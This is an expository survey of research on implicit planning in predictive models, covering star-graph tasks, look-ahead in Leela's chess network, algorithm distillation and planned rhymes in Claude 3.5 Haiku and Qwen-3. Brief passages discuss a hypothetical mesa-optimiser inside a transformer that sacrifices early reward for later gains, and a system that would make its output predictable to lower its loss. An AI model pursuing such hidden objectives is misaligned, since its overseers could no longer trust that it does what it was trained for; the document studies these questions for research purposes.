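A network can pre-cache without planning. In one toy task from Rofin and colleagues' study, a two-layer network must work out which tokens most often came right after the token A. To do this, it has to mark the tokens that follow an A so that later positions can find them. Myopic models could not learn this, because the mark is useful only at later positions. But the mark is not a plan, since it represents neither a future outcome nor steps toward one.

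A network can also plan without pre-caching. In the bookkeeping sentence, a representation of *accountant* helps the network choose "an" immediately and later helps it predict the noun. The representation is both a breadcrumb by Wu and colleagues' definition and what Hanna and Ameisen mean by backward planning. The loss on "an" can train it directly, so myopic training would not remove the incentive to learn it.

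This affects how we should read another of Rofin and colleagues' results. In Google's two-billion-parameter language model Gemma 2, they deleted individual features and compared the effect on the next prediction with the effect on later ones. They also trained a linear map to predict tokens up to five positions beyond the next one. Features that mainly affected later predictions contributed less to this map than features that mainly affected the next prediction. Rofin and colleagues conclude that looking ahead in language models comes from overlap between the features needed at different positions, and not from implicit planning. The claim about overlap follows from their data, but the claim about planning holds only if planning has to mean pre-caching, and a plan that shapes the very next word doesn't require pre-caching.

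They also describe a less purposeful source of information about the future, circuit sharing. A transformer uses the same weights at every position, so a feature that gradient descent builds for one position also appears at positions where it has no use. In a network trained on random games of Othello, a board game, they measured how much each part of the gradient had contributed to the network's representation of the board. For squares that didn't affect which moves were legal next, the contribution from the immediate prediction was indistinguishable from zero. Pre-caching contributed a little, and circuit sharing apparently more. The network still represented these squares, though less well than the others. A predictor can therefore learn to represent more of the board than its next prediction requires, as a planner would need to.

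### Giving up accuracy now for easier predictions later

A predictor might also look ahead in a stronger sense, by making a worse prediction now so that later ones are easier. Reinforcement learning agents often make this kind of trade. In the four-state example, the agent at A, whose values follow the Bellman equation, passes up a reward of 1 at B because C leads to a reward of 10. A predictor would behave the same way if it treated accuracy as a reward to add up over time.

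In an online discussion of GPT-3, one participant proposed a test for planning. Researchers would insert long runs of an invented nonsense token at random points in the training text, often mid-sentence. After the first nonsense token, the rest of the run is easy to predict. They would check whether the trained model predicts the start of a run more often than runs actually start. If it does, it may be incurring a higher loss now in exchange for the easy predictions that would follow.

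Ordinary training gives a model no reason to raise a token's probability in order to influence the text that follows. Suppose that one token in a thousand in ordinary text is followed by a run of 100 nonsense tokens. The best probability for the start of a run is 0.001. If the model raises it to 0.5, its loss on every ordinary token goes up by about 0.69 nats. Its loss falls by about 6.2 nats when a run does start, but that averages only 0.006 nats per token. The rest of the run adds no benefit, because the model's prediction doesn't affect whether the run appears in the training text.

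The result would change if a system wrote its own text and was rewarded for making it predictable. If it started a run, the next 99 tokens would have almost no loss, compared with perhaps 3 nats per token for ordinary text. Self-fulfilling predictions, which people or programs make true by acting on them, raise a similar possibility outside the training data.

Nobody seems to have published results from this test. Its proposer expected that a reinforcement learning system could show the effect but that GPT-3 would not. Another participant replied that the test reveals little about planning, since a GPT-like model could learn that nonsense tends to repeat. Looking only at the first token of each run would partly answer that objection. The more important reply was that the training process has no built-in pressure toward Bellman-like behaviour, but the data can supply some. For instance, a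 network learning to predict the moves of a chess program that uses tree search would benefit from computing something like the program's backed-up values. It would then represent tradeoffs between present and future within the game, without sacrificing its own present accuracy for future accuracy.

### How next-token training fails on a simple planning problem

Bachmann and Nagarajan designed a problem in which a short plan would remove nearly all of the loss, but ordinary training did not find the plan. The problem asks for the whole path from the centre of a star-shaped graph to a goal. Xu and colleagues took their star-shaped graphs from this work but ask only for the first node on the path.

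Here is a small case. Node 7 is the centre, with two arms:

- 7 → 3 → 9 → 4
- 7 → 5 → 2 → 8

The model receives the six connections in random order, along with the start (7) and the goal (8). It must write the path 7, 5, 2, 8. The easy way is to work backward, since only 2 leads to 8 and only 5 leads to 2. The model has to do this internally before it writes the 5.

Next-token training gets in the way because it shows the model the correct answer so far (teacher-forcing). When the model has to predict the 2, it can already see the 5, so it only needs to find the connection that starts with 5 and copy the other end. The same trick gives the 8. Bachmann and Nagarajan call it the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its trainer's involuntary cues. The model learns this simple trick quickly, and then the later nodes have almost no loss left to train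 it to work back from the goal.

That leaves the first step, where the trick fails because the centre has several connections. To choose between 3 and 5, the model must trace the arm back from the goal within a forward pass, and a single token now provides all the training signal. If the model gets any step wrong, it ends up at an arbitrary node and its answer is no better than a guess. Suppose the path has five steps and the model might learn any of ten operations for each. Only one of the 10⁵ combinations lowers the loss, so training gets no signal from a partly correct one. Bachmann and Nagarajan prove, under some assumptions, that the search time grows exponentially with the number of steps.

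Their experiments fit this account. They trained small transformers from scratch, and also trained a pretrained GPT-2 Large and Mamba, which has a different architecture, on 200,000 graphs. The models fitted the training data perfectly. On new graphs of the same shape, they found the right path about as often as picking an arm at random would, which is 20% of the time with five arms. Training the models that needed less compute for up to 500 passes over the data didn't help. They also gave the trained models the first node of a random arm and let them continue. In nearly every setting, the models followed that arm to its end, whether or not it led to the goal.

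Two changes to the training show that the problem was learnable. The first reversed the target path, so that it ran from the goal to the centre. Even models trained from scratch solved this version, because each node has only one possible predecessor. The second, called teacherless training, replaced the visible answer with placeholder tokens, so that the model had to predict the whole path from the graph alone. On most graphs this was too hard for the models to fit even the training data. It worked on some of the easier graphs, where the models learned the nodes nearest the goal first, as if they had found the backward route themselves.

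### Replies and fixes

Later work has questioned how general this failure is. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) notes that teacherless training worked inconsistently, but still counts its successes as evidence against teacher-forcing. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) agrees that the cheat absorbs the training signal from all but one token. Standard transformers can represent a solution, but the paper leaves open whether teacher-forcing can teach them one.

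Xu and colleagues found that a small transformer could learn to plan from next-token training alone, but no further than three steps. Their models had to name only the first node, so they had no visible path to copy from and no cheat. Removing the cheat is therefore not enough to get longer plans, which supports Bachmann and Nagarajan's claim that a single all-or-nothing answer is very hard to learn from. On graphs with three or more arms, the transformer's attention was concentrated on the path between the goal and the centre when it succeeded, and spread evenly over the arms when it failed. Attention patterns are only suggestive, but these are consistent with a network that traces the path backward.

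The training runs also show that a simple heuristic develops before planning does. The models first learned to name any node next to the centre, which raised their accuracy to the level of guessing. They then either learned the full method and reached perfect accuracy, or memorised the training graphs. Fine-tuned large models went through similar stages.

Training also discovers less than the network can represent. Xu and colleagues taught the small transformer to write out the backward path, then gradually removed the written steps. By the end, it could solve six-step problems with two arms in a single forward pass, twice the depth it had reached without this training. Training on a mixture of short and long problems similarly gives a model partial successes to build on.

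Another approach is to change the training objective. In multi-token prediction, the network predicts several upcoming tokens at each position. It hasn't seen the predecessors of some of these tokens, so it can't predict them all by copying along the path. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) reports that this method succeeds on star graphs where next-token training fails. The paper also introduces a binary-tree problem in which the next node isn't obvious from the revealed ones.

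The gains from multi-token prediction depend on the problem, though. On graphs with five arms of length five, *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025) found that multi-token prediction also failed, and only a model trained to predict the order of upcoming tokens reached perfect accuracy. On random directed graphs, *Understanding and Enhancing the Planning Capability of Language Models via Multi-Token Prediction* (2025) found that predicting two tokens helped on the harder paths, but less as the graphs grew. With 300 nodes, the network needed larger internal vectors to beat ordinary training. Objectives of this kind can also make next-token prediction worse on ordinary text. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) found this consistently in a comparison that included story data.

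*Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) describes the star-graph task as a minimal textbook example of a problem designed to defeat next-token learning. It attributes the failure to optimisation under that objective, since more data does not help. It also distinguishes graphs given in the prompt, as they are here, from graphs a model has memorised in its weights.

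Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that ordinary text causes the same problem. In a novel, a conflict may come before the backstory that later resolves it, so the novelist has to settle the backstory before writing the conflict. A model that reads the conflict and the backstory can predict much of the resolution by simple deduction, and may never learn how the novelist planned the three together. They expect such a model to write stories with arbitrary conflicts and contrived endings. They say this conjecture would be hard to test. In at least one respect, planning is easier to learn from ordinary text than from a star graph, because even a vague idea of where a story is going can help a model predict the next word slightly better.

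## Does a network trained to predict a planner's moves learn to plan?

If any data can teach a predictor to plan, a planner's recorded moves should, because the planner chose each one by looking ahead. Most of the evidence comes from chess, and the most closely studied network is the one in Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine similar to AlphaZero.

### How Leela's policy network learns from search

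As in AlphaZero, a policy network suggests moves and a tree search explores them. Training turns the search's visit counts into fractions and uses them as the network's target:

$$L = -\sum_a \frac{N(a)}{\sum_b N(b)} \log p_\theta(a)$$

Here *N(a)* is the number of times the search visited move *a*, and *p* is the probability the network gives that move. If 720 of the search's 800 visits are to a sacrifice, the target for that move is 0.9. The loss is the next-token loss, except that the target is a set of fractions instead of a single right answer.

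In the usual AlphaZero-style loop, the network guides the searches that produce its later training data. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) reports that the version discussed here instead learned by supervised learning from searches that an earlier model had run, so its own outputs never affected its training data. It is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters, and it gives a probability for every legal move in one forward pass.

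### Finding a future move inside the network

Jenner and colleagues removed the tree search and tested whether the network looks ahead on its own. This is easier to study in Leela than in a language model because the network treats each of the 64 squares like a token, so each square has its own activations. The score for a move depends only on the final activations at the squares where the piece starts and lands. The researchers guessed that information about later moves would also be stored at the squares those moves involve.

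They started with 900,000 puzzles from the chess site Lichess, each with one winning move and a recorded best line for both sides. They threw out the puzzles that the full network got wrong and those that a smaller, weaker version of Leela could solve, since simple rules might be enough for the easier ones. That left about 22,500. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White moves a rook to h4, which is checkmate.

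For each puzzle, they made a small change to the position, such as adding or removing a piece. They picked changes that had a large effect on the full network's choice and a small effect on the weaker one's. Then they copied activations from the changed position into the forward pass for the original, one square and one layer at a time. If the network chooses the knight move because of the rook move to h4 that follows, then disturbing the activations at h4 should make the knight move less likely, even though the knight never goes there.

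In layer 10, patching the square where the player's follow-up move lands lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to take a probability of 50% down to 13%. (The log odds of a probability *p* are the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*).) The largest effect from any other square in each puzzle averaged only 0.55, leaving out the altered square and the first move's landing square, where the researchers expected effects.

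They also found an attention head in layer 12 that carries information from the follow-up's landing square to the first move's landing square (from h4 to g6 in the example). Cutting the link between those two squares lowered the log odds of the right move by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. Cutting the head's other 4,095 links together had a much smaller effect. Other heads attend along the paths that rooks, bishops or knights can take. When the follow-up was a rook move, for example, the researchers stopped the rook heads from carrying information out of the square where the rook landed. In puzzles whose best line went on further, blocking the matching heads lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of cases. So the network seems to compute some of what a piece would do after it arrives.

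A probe that compared pairs of squares identified the follow-up move's landing square with 92% accuracy, versus 15% on a network with random weights. This result is interesting because of the patching results, since *Where's the Plan?* found that several language models don't use information that a probe can read from them.

The results come close to backward planning as Hanna and Ameisen define it, because a representation of a later move affects the choice of an earlier one. However, patching the square of the opponent's reply, which comes between those two moves, had no comparable effect. Jenner and colleagues aren't sure why, but suggest that the reply may simply be obvious in most of these puzzles. The selection of puzzles also limits the result. In 83% of them, compared with 47% of the original set, the opponent's reply landed on the square the player had just moved to, usually to capture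 a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in the other 17%. The study shows that the network looks ahead in some hard positions, but not how often it does so in ordinary play.

### How far ahead, and how many lines

Jenner and colleagues followed a single line of play for two of the player's own moves. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the tests to the player's third and fourth moves (the fifth and seventh counting both sides). Patching the landing square of the player's third move affected the choice of the first in most types of puzzle. The evidence for the fourth move was weaker, though probes still detected it slightly better in the trained network than in a random one. Cruz concludes that the look-ahead ends at about this depth.

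Cruz also tested whether the network considers more than one line, using 609 positions with two roughly equal first moves. Disturbing the square of the follow-up move in one line often made the network more likely to choose the first move of the other. This is what we would expect from a network that compares the two continuations.

How the network does this depends a lot on the type of position. The layer-12 head matters most when the opponent captures on the square the player has just moved to, and it matters more when the line ends in checkmate. In puzzles where the first three moves land on different squares, no single head stood out. But the layer-12 head responds to the same pattern of squares whether the pattern comes at the start of a line or two moves later. This could be a general procedure that the network reuses at different depths, or a collection of learned patterns that each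 cover a few moves. Cruz says the experiments can't settle whether this is true planning or sophisticated pattern matching, and suggests trying positions under slightly altered rules. This would be one way to run the test in which we change what actions lead to.

A plan can also be present without determining the output. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, read out the move the same network would choose if its computation stopped after each layer. In many puzzles, a middle or late layer ranked the winning move first, but the final output did not. They repeated the look-ahead tests on 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles. The results were similar to those on solved puzzles, though the effects were somewhat smaller, and probes could read the follow-up move with up to 79% accuracy (90% on solved puzzles).

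In 87% of the forgotten puzzles the winning line involved a sacrifice, and in 68% the network replaced the right move with a quiet one. Sandmann and colleagues argue that a learned preference for safe play overrides the result of the look-ahead. To test this, they steered the network at a late layer to give less weight to the opponent's threats, and it then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. The same steering also let the network solve about a third of the general-set puzzles it had not solved at any layer, so the steering must do more than uncover answers that were already there.

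The network is trained to predict the search, and the quiet move it preferred was a bad prediction. When Sandmann and colleagues ran the training search on the forgotten puzzles, it gave the winning move 93.1% of its visits on average. This differs from the Maia-2 result, where leaving the best move unused made the network a better predictor of weak players. Positions like the forgotten puzzles probably never came up in Leela's training. The late layers help in general play, where a version that stopped one layer early had a rating of 1670 in the researchers' tournament, compared with 2268 for the full network.

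Leela's developers have since released stronger networks, and their paper *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) notes that the look-ahead study used an older one. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied a newer network, BT4, by breaking its computation into thousands of simpler features. For each position, they found the 100 features that most influenced each of the network's top two moves. The two sets overlapped by only 7% on average, and by less than 2% when the network strongly preferred one move. The network therefore seems to evaluate candidate moves in parallel and largely separately. This is compatible with looking ahead along each line, but also with judging each move by its immediate features. In one case study, Lin and colleagues did find the kind of look-ahead that Jenner and colleagues had found.

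Another of their cases shows how unreliable this computation can be. White can give checkmate in one move with the queen, which any tree search would find immediately, but BT4 gives that move a probability of 28.8%, less than it gives a pawn capture. Removing a white pawn that seemed irrelevant to the mate raised the probability to 91.7%. Lin and colleagues trace the error to features that give too much weight to White's defensive needs. This resembles the older network's preference for safety, though it is only one position.

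### Strong chess without search at run time

Leela's network learned from its predecessor's searches. Ruoss and colleagues instead trained transformers on evaluations from a conventional engine, Stockfish 16. They took 10 million human games and had Stockfish spend 50 milliseconds on every legal move in every position, which gave 15.3 billion estimates of the chance of winning. Their largest transformer, with 270 million parameters, learned to predict these estimates from the position and the move. To play, a program runs the network on each legal move and picks the one with the highest predicted chance of winning, without searching through the moves that could follow.

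| Player | Search during play | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer trained on Stockfish | No | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Leela, policy network only | No | 2292 | 88.6% |
| AlphaZero, policy network only | No | 1777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero, 400 simulations | Yes | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Leela, 400 simulations | Yes | 2858 | 99.6% |
| Stockfish, 50 ms per legal move | Yes | 2711 | 99.8% |

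On Lichess, the transformer reached a rating of 2895 against human players, but only 2299 against other programs. Ruoss and colleagues think the gap may come partly from the different pools of players and partly from occasional tactical mistakes, which programs punish more severely than humans do.

The network can't have looked up its answers, because only 1.3% of the 10,000 puzzle positions appeared in the training data and almost every game soon reaches a position nobody has played before. Ruoss and colleagues conclude that it learned an approximate version of Stockfish's search-based evaluation. But we can't tell from this how the network computes that approximation. It might follow lines of play in its layers, or recognise many small patterns that together predict what a search would find. Either method could give good values for new positions.

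Experiments with depth offer some evidence of planning. A network that works through a line of moves one step at a time would need multiple layers, so Ruoss and colleagues varied the number of layers while keeping the number of parameters fixed. The network solved 55% of the test puzzles with two layers, 80% with eight and 81% with 16, but did no better with 32 than with eight. More layers would help many kinds of computation, though, and the four-layer network did worse than the two-layer one. Jenner and colleagues point out that the network is similar to Leela's in architecture and strength, so it may also have learned to look ahead, but this inference rests only on the similarity between the two networks.

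Whatever planning the network does, it doesn't keep a plan from one move to the next. It chooses each move from scratch, and Stockfish's labels treat a mate in three and a mate in five as equally certain wins. In winning positions, the network therefore sometimes switched between different ways of giving mate without completing any of them. Ruoss and colleagues had to let Stockfish choose among the top moves in these positions.

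### Graph search gets harder to learn as graphs grow

In chess, we rarely know how many steps a network has to compute, because recognizing a pattern can replace several of them. With artificial graphs, researchers can set the number of steps and remove the shortcuts. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024) trained small transformers to take a graph's one-way connections, along with a start and a goal, and name the next node on a path from start to goal. The labels came from correct paths, so the network was again learning to predict the output of a search.

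What the network learned depended on the training graphs. In ordinary random graphs the goal is usually one or two steps away, and a network trained on them did poorly when it had to look five steps ahead. A second training set was balanced so that every distance was equally common and simple heuristics didn't help. A six-layer network trained on 883 million of these examples, with up to 41 nodes each, was nearly perfect on new graphs of every type tested. When the training distances stopped at 12 steps, the network also handled 13 and 14, but nothing longer.

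The researchers disturbed the attention links one at a time to work out how the successful networks solved the problem. The activations for each node store a set of nodes that can be reached from it. If node 1's set includes node 3, and node 3's set includes node 5, an attention step can merge the two sets so that node 1's set also includes node 5. This happens for all the nodes at once, and the distance covered can double with each layer. This procedure accounted for almost all the examples they examined, and their method didn't find it in an untrained network. This is the clearest case in this section of a network that learned a search procedure from only the search's answers.

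As the maximum size of the graphs grew, the fraction of networks that learned the task fell almost to zero. The researchers trained eight-layer networks from 14 random starting points for each graph size, with 236 million examples per network, and counted a network as successful if its training accuracy reached 99.5%. On graphs of up to 31 nodes, network size had no clear effect on how much training was needed to find the solution. Networks with only three layers could learn the task if they were allowed to write out a depth-first search, which follows one path until it fails and then backs up, but this also became harder to learn as the graphs grew.

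These limits applied to small networks trained from scratch in 2024, and the researchers acknowledged that much larger models or a different training schedule might do better. Xu and colleagues' 2026 results support a different training schedule more than larger models, since large language models managed only a few more steps than a small transformer. Written steps also helped much more in their experiments, probably because tracing a star graph back from its goal never involves a choice.

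Larger graphs aren't necessarily harder to learn. *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others* (2025) trained networks to tell whether one node can be reached from another. On grid-shaped graphs, accuracy approached 100% as the graphs grew, because larger grids supplied more training pairs. Networks learned the task less well on graphs made of disconnected chains. On a grid, a network can answer by comparing the learned vectors for the two nodes, much as we could compare map coordinates, without following a path. High accuracy on grids is therefore weak evidence of search.

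### Predicting an agent that is still learning

A chess engine's skill stays the same from one game to the next. A reinforcement learning agent improves, and a record of its training contains its early failures, its experiments and its later success. *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation* (2022) trained a transformer to predict the next action in records like these. The loss has the same form as the loss for text:

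$$L_t = -\log p_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)$$

Here *a* is the learner's next action and *h* is the history of all its observations, actions and rewards so far. The history has to cover many attempts at the task, or the improvement won't be visible in it.

Suppose each task has two levers, one of which usually pays, and the learners begin by trying both and gradually settle on the better one. The better lever differs between tasks, so the transformer has to use the earlier rewards to predict a learner's 50th choice. After training, a program gives the transformer a new task, carries out the actions it predicts and adds the resulting rewards to its input. At first the transformer predicts a beginner's choices, so the program tries both levers. Once the input shows that the left lever usually pays, the transformer predicts that a learner with that history would pull it, and performance improves while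 the weights stay fixed. A transformer trained only on experts, who pull the better lever from the start, would have had no examples of finding out which lever is better.

The researchers found this kind of improvement in several environments, including some with rare rewards and some with image inputs. The transformer could also learn from less experience than the algorithm it had copied.

Later work suggests the result is less robust than it first appeared. *N-Gram Induction Heads for In-Context RL* (2024) notes that the method may need histories from thousands of separate learners, and that the ability to learn from context can fade as training continues. *Scaling Algorithm Distillation for Continuous Control with Mamba* (2025) finds that the method becomes unstable when the histories are too sparse. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026), a survey, treats the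 choice of histories as the critical design decision. It also warns that such a model may be recalling memorised answers or identifying which familiar task it faces, rather than learning a new task.

### Is there an agent in the model, or only a prediction of one?

People who discussed the 2022 result online disagreed about what it showed. One took it as more evidence that generative models can contain agents. Another accepted only that a model trained to imitate agents can learn to behave like one, and saw no evidence that a model trained to generate text or serve as a tool would suddenly develop an internal agent. A third called the transformer a proof of concept for a powerful mesa-optimiser. Someone else replied that a worrying mesa-optimiser would give up reward in early episodes to gain more in later ones, and that the result gave no evidence of this.

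Part of the disagreement is about which system we mean. The transformer, together with the program that carries out its predictions and feeds back the rewards, acts like an agent. It tries different actions, and its choices shift toward those that bring more reward. But the transformer could be selecting actions either because they will bring reward or because a learner would probably take them. It was trained only to predict recorded actions accurately, so training favoured reward-seeking choices only to the extent that the recorded learners made them.

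The strongest evidence for an agent inside the transformer is that it could learn faster than its source, since we might expect a mere copy to learn just as slowly. But a predictor could also learn faster if its training records left out some of the episodes. In a record that keeps every tenth episode, the source appears to improve ten times as fast, and a transformer that predicted that record accurately would improve at the same rate.

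We can distinguish the two explanations when the learners share a bad habit. Suppose every learner in the training data stops trying the second lever after three wins in a row on the first, even though the second might give more reward. A transformer that predicts learners would stop too, while one that selected actions for their reward would keep exploring whenever that was likely to increase its reward, and would lose some accuracy as a predictor. When the recorded learners are good at their tasks, the two kinds of transformer behave almost identically, so we can't tell from high scores which one training has produced.

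## Do language models plan their text before they write it?

Leela's network learned from the output of a search, so every move in its training data had a plan behind it. Training on ordinary text rewards planning less, because people plan only some of what they write and many words are easy to predict from the few before them.

Hanna and Ameisen count a word as planned only if the model represents it in advance and that representation causes both the word itself (forward planning) and earlier words that fit it (backward planning). A probe can test only whether the model represents the word in advance.

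### Why decoding future words isn't enough

Much of the earlier research looked for information about future text in a model's activations and treated finding it as evidence of planning. But a probe would also find such information in Hanna and Ameisen's example of a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6, even though that model only has to add two each time.

Hanna and Ameisen checked whether this problem affects a real result. Dong and colleagues, in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs* (2025), had models write stories and trained probes to predict facts about each story from the activations on the prompt. In a similar experiment, Hanna and Ameisen gave each model the first sentence of 1,000 children's stories and had it write a second sentence that introduced a new animal. They used probes on the activations at the last token of the prompt to predict which of four common animals would appear.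 On Llama-3 8B, which Dong and colleagues had also used, the probes scored between 0.6 and 0.7 in every layer but the first, where 1 is a perfect score. This was similar to the original finding.

They then took the last-token activations from a prompt that had led to a different animal and copied them into the forward pass at every layer. If those activations held the plan, the model should have switched to the other animal. It did so in fewer than 10% of cases, and usually the animal didn't change at all. The words before the animal weren't specific to it either. In one sentence, "a small, curious fox darted into the garage", but a cat or a squirrel could also be small and curious.

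The models may still have had a plan, because the patch changed only one token and a plan spread over several tokens of the story could have survived it. But the probes had read that same token, so whatever they found there had little influence on the choice of animal.

### Planned rhymes in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Rhyming couplets are a better test, because the last word of the second line must fit a rhyme that is set before the model starts that line. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". It could have improvised, writing a sensible line and choosing a rhyme only at the end, or it could have settled on "rabbit" first and written toward it.

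To find out, the researchers used a transcoder, an auxiliary network that imitates the model's MLPs in a form that is easier to read. The simplest kind imitates one MLP at a time:

$$z = f(W_{enc}\,h + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{m} = W_{dec}\,z + b_{dec}$$

Here *h* is the input to the MLP, *m̂* is the imitation of its output, *f* is a simple nonlinear function, and the *W*s and *b*s are learned. The entries of *z* are called features. Training keeps most features at zero on any given input, and many of the nonzero ones respond to something we can name, such as rabbits or words that rhyme with "it". To test a feature, researchers change its value, giving *z′*, and add *W*<sub>dec</sub>(*z′* − *z*) to the real MLP's output. Lindsey and colleagues used a version that covers all the layers together and has 30 million features.

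The researchers found features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Features for the sound of "it" activated features for the rhyme, which activated the features for the two candidate words. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model tended to end the line with "habit" instead, and the middle of the line changed too, as in "His hunger was a powerful habit". In the original line, the planned word also influenced the words before it, because the "rabbit" features promoted features for comparisons, which led to "like a".

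The researchers suppressed the features for "rabbit" and "habit" and added one for "green", taken from a different poem. They tried this at one token after another, and it had an effect only at the line break. They also injected "rabbit" and "green" into 25 randomly chosen poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases.

The 70% measures forward planning, since it counts only the last word. Backward planning is harder to judge from the paper's samples. After a first line about moonlight, the model wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", where "meadow" and "verdant" clearly lead up to the last word. But in a poem about a bot named Claude, it wrote "who tried to be helpful and green", which just ends in the wrong word.

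Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the other poems, the transcoder may have missed the features, or the model may not have planned. The researchers also say their method gives a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the examples they publish are successes. The couplets therefore show that Haiku can plan a line, but not how often it does.

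### Planning an article or a verb

Hanna and Ameisen looked for planning over a much shorter distance in Qwen-3, a family of open models, using transcoders for five sizes from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. In each of their three tasks, the model has to write a small word whose form depends on a later word:

| Prompt | Next word | Planned word |
|---|---|---|
| Someone who handles financial records is | an | accountant |
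| There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there | is | 1 |
| El animal marino con ocho tentáculos es | el | pulpo (octopus) |

The first task has 458 examples, and 353 of them need "a". A model that always wrote "a" would be right 77% of the time without planning, so the researchers report recall separately for "a" and "an". Recall is how often the model writes a form when it is the correct one. Every model recalled "a" more than 80% of the time. Recall of "an" was zero for the two smallest models, rose through the 4B and 8B models, and passed 80% only at 14B.

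On the second task, the models below 8B usually failed when the answer was "is", and those from 8B up were always right. The small models could work out the number but didn't use it to choose the verb. When the researchers supplied the wrong verb, these models still gave the right number and wrote things like "there are 1 dog". On the Spanish task, recall of "la", the less common article, never passed 60%, and the researchers found few planning features. They suspect that Qwen-3 isn't very good at Spanish.

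For each example, Hanna and Ameisen collected the features that represented the planned word and were active just before the article or verb. They set these features to zero where the model had answered correctly and multiplied them by five where it had answered wrongly. On the article task, zeroing made the models worse at "an" and boosting made them much better. Performance on "a" hardly changed, because a model can produce "a" by default, without using the planned word. Boosting worked in the 4B and 8B models too, so these models seem to have the right connections but often fail to activate the features strongly enough. When they failed on "an", they had far fewer planning features active than when they succeeded. Boosting the same number of randomly chosen features didn't help.

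Most of the effect of these interventions must pass through intermediate features, such as ones that promote "an". A less interesting explanation would be that the direction for *accountant* in the network happens to point partly toward "an", so that boosting one directly raises the score of the other. To check, the researchers repeated the interventions while holding all the model's other features fixed, which leaves only this direct path. Zeroing then did less damage, and boosting hurt as often as it helped.

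Another possibility is that the model treats "an accountant" as a single long word, and so has nothing to plan. Hanna and Ameisen reply that this is much less plausible for "is 1". They also tested ten Chinese sentences in which the noun determines the measure word before it, much as English speakers say a *loaf* of bread and a *sheet* of paper. When they suppressed the features for one sentence's noun and boosted those for another's, the measure word in the larger models switched to match the new noun about half the time. Direct effects alone switched it about half as often. Ten sentences is a small sample, but the result suggests that the mechanism isn't limited to English articles.

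These experiments meet all three requirements, though only for a word that comes right after the next one.

### Couplets in Qwen-3

Hanna and Ameisen then tested for longer plans with 985 first lines of couplets on 43 topics. The 14B model completed about 60% of them with an exact rhyme, and about 80% if we also count pairs that share only a vowel sound, such as "craze" and "page".

The features they found suggest that the larger Qwen models mostly improvise. The model begins the second line with little sign of a plan. A few words from the end, features for "near the end of a line of poetry" become active and cause attention steps to read from the end of the first line. These steps bring the rhyme's sound forward, which raises the scores of words that rhyme. When the researchers activated the near-the-end features too early, the larger models rhymed more than two words too early and sometimes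 kept rhyming, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray". On couplets chosen because the model had rhymed them, suppressing these features cut the larger models' rhyming from 100% to below 20%.

To test for forward planning, the researchers suppressed the features for one rhyme at the end of the first line and boosted the features for another. The 14B model then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, a fair result given that it rhymes only 60% of the time without steering. Steering also changed the middle of the second line, and in the 8B and 14B models this change was larger than the variation from random sampling.

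Hanna and Ameisen then tested whether the different middle prepared for the new rhyme. They removed the last word from both the original line and the steered line, and had the steered model complete each one. If the steered line had prepared for the new rhyme, the model should have finished it with that rhyme more easily. The model did about equally well with both lines. The 8B and 14B models did slightly better with the steered line, but not by enough for the researchers to conclude that these models plan backward.

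For some couplets, the 14B model did have features for a specific upcoming word, such as "night" before the phrase "in the night". Hanna and Ameisen used features like these to steer models as the models continued fragments of children's stories. In one continuation, a girl saw a cat "and started to follow it", which steering changed to "in the night". The researchers counted a success only if the model wrote the target word, the text stayed coherent up to that point, and the words before the target had changed to suit it. The largest model succeeded in only 10% of cases. The success rate rose with model size, so the researchers expect larger models to do better.

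### Rhymes and answers in 23 open models

In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) reach the more positive conclusion that implicit planning is universal and appears in models as small as one billion parameters. They tested 23 models of up to 32 billion parameters from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. They steer the model at a single token and don't need a transcoder. To find the direction that switches a rhyme from *-ing* to *-ight*, for example, they average the activations at the end of 85 lines that rhyme with "night" and subtract the average for 85 lines that rhyme with "king".

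Gemma 2 9B, for example, followed a line about a bird's wing with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered toward *-ight*, it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". Nearly all the models produced the new rhyme under steering about as often as they normally produced the correct one.

To test for backward planning, they delete the first line of the couplet and the last word of the second, then ask the model to complete the remaining text. Given only "Soaring above bathed in a golden", a model will probably write "light", even though the line it would rhyme with is gone. If models chose a rhyme only on reaching the end of a line, the regenerated word would belong to the couplet's rhyme family no more often than chance. In every model, it belonged to that family more often than chance.

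The steered lines led back to the new rhyme about as often as the ordinary lines led back to the original one. This is hard to explain unless the rhyme influenced the middle of the line. A line about birds might lead to "sing" because of its topic, but the first line's topic was the same in both cases.

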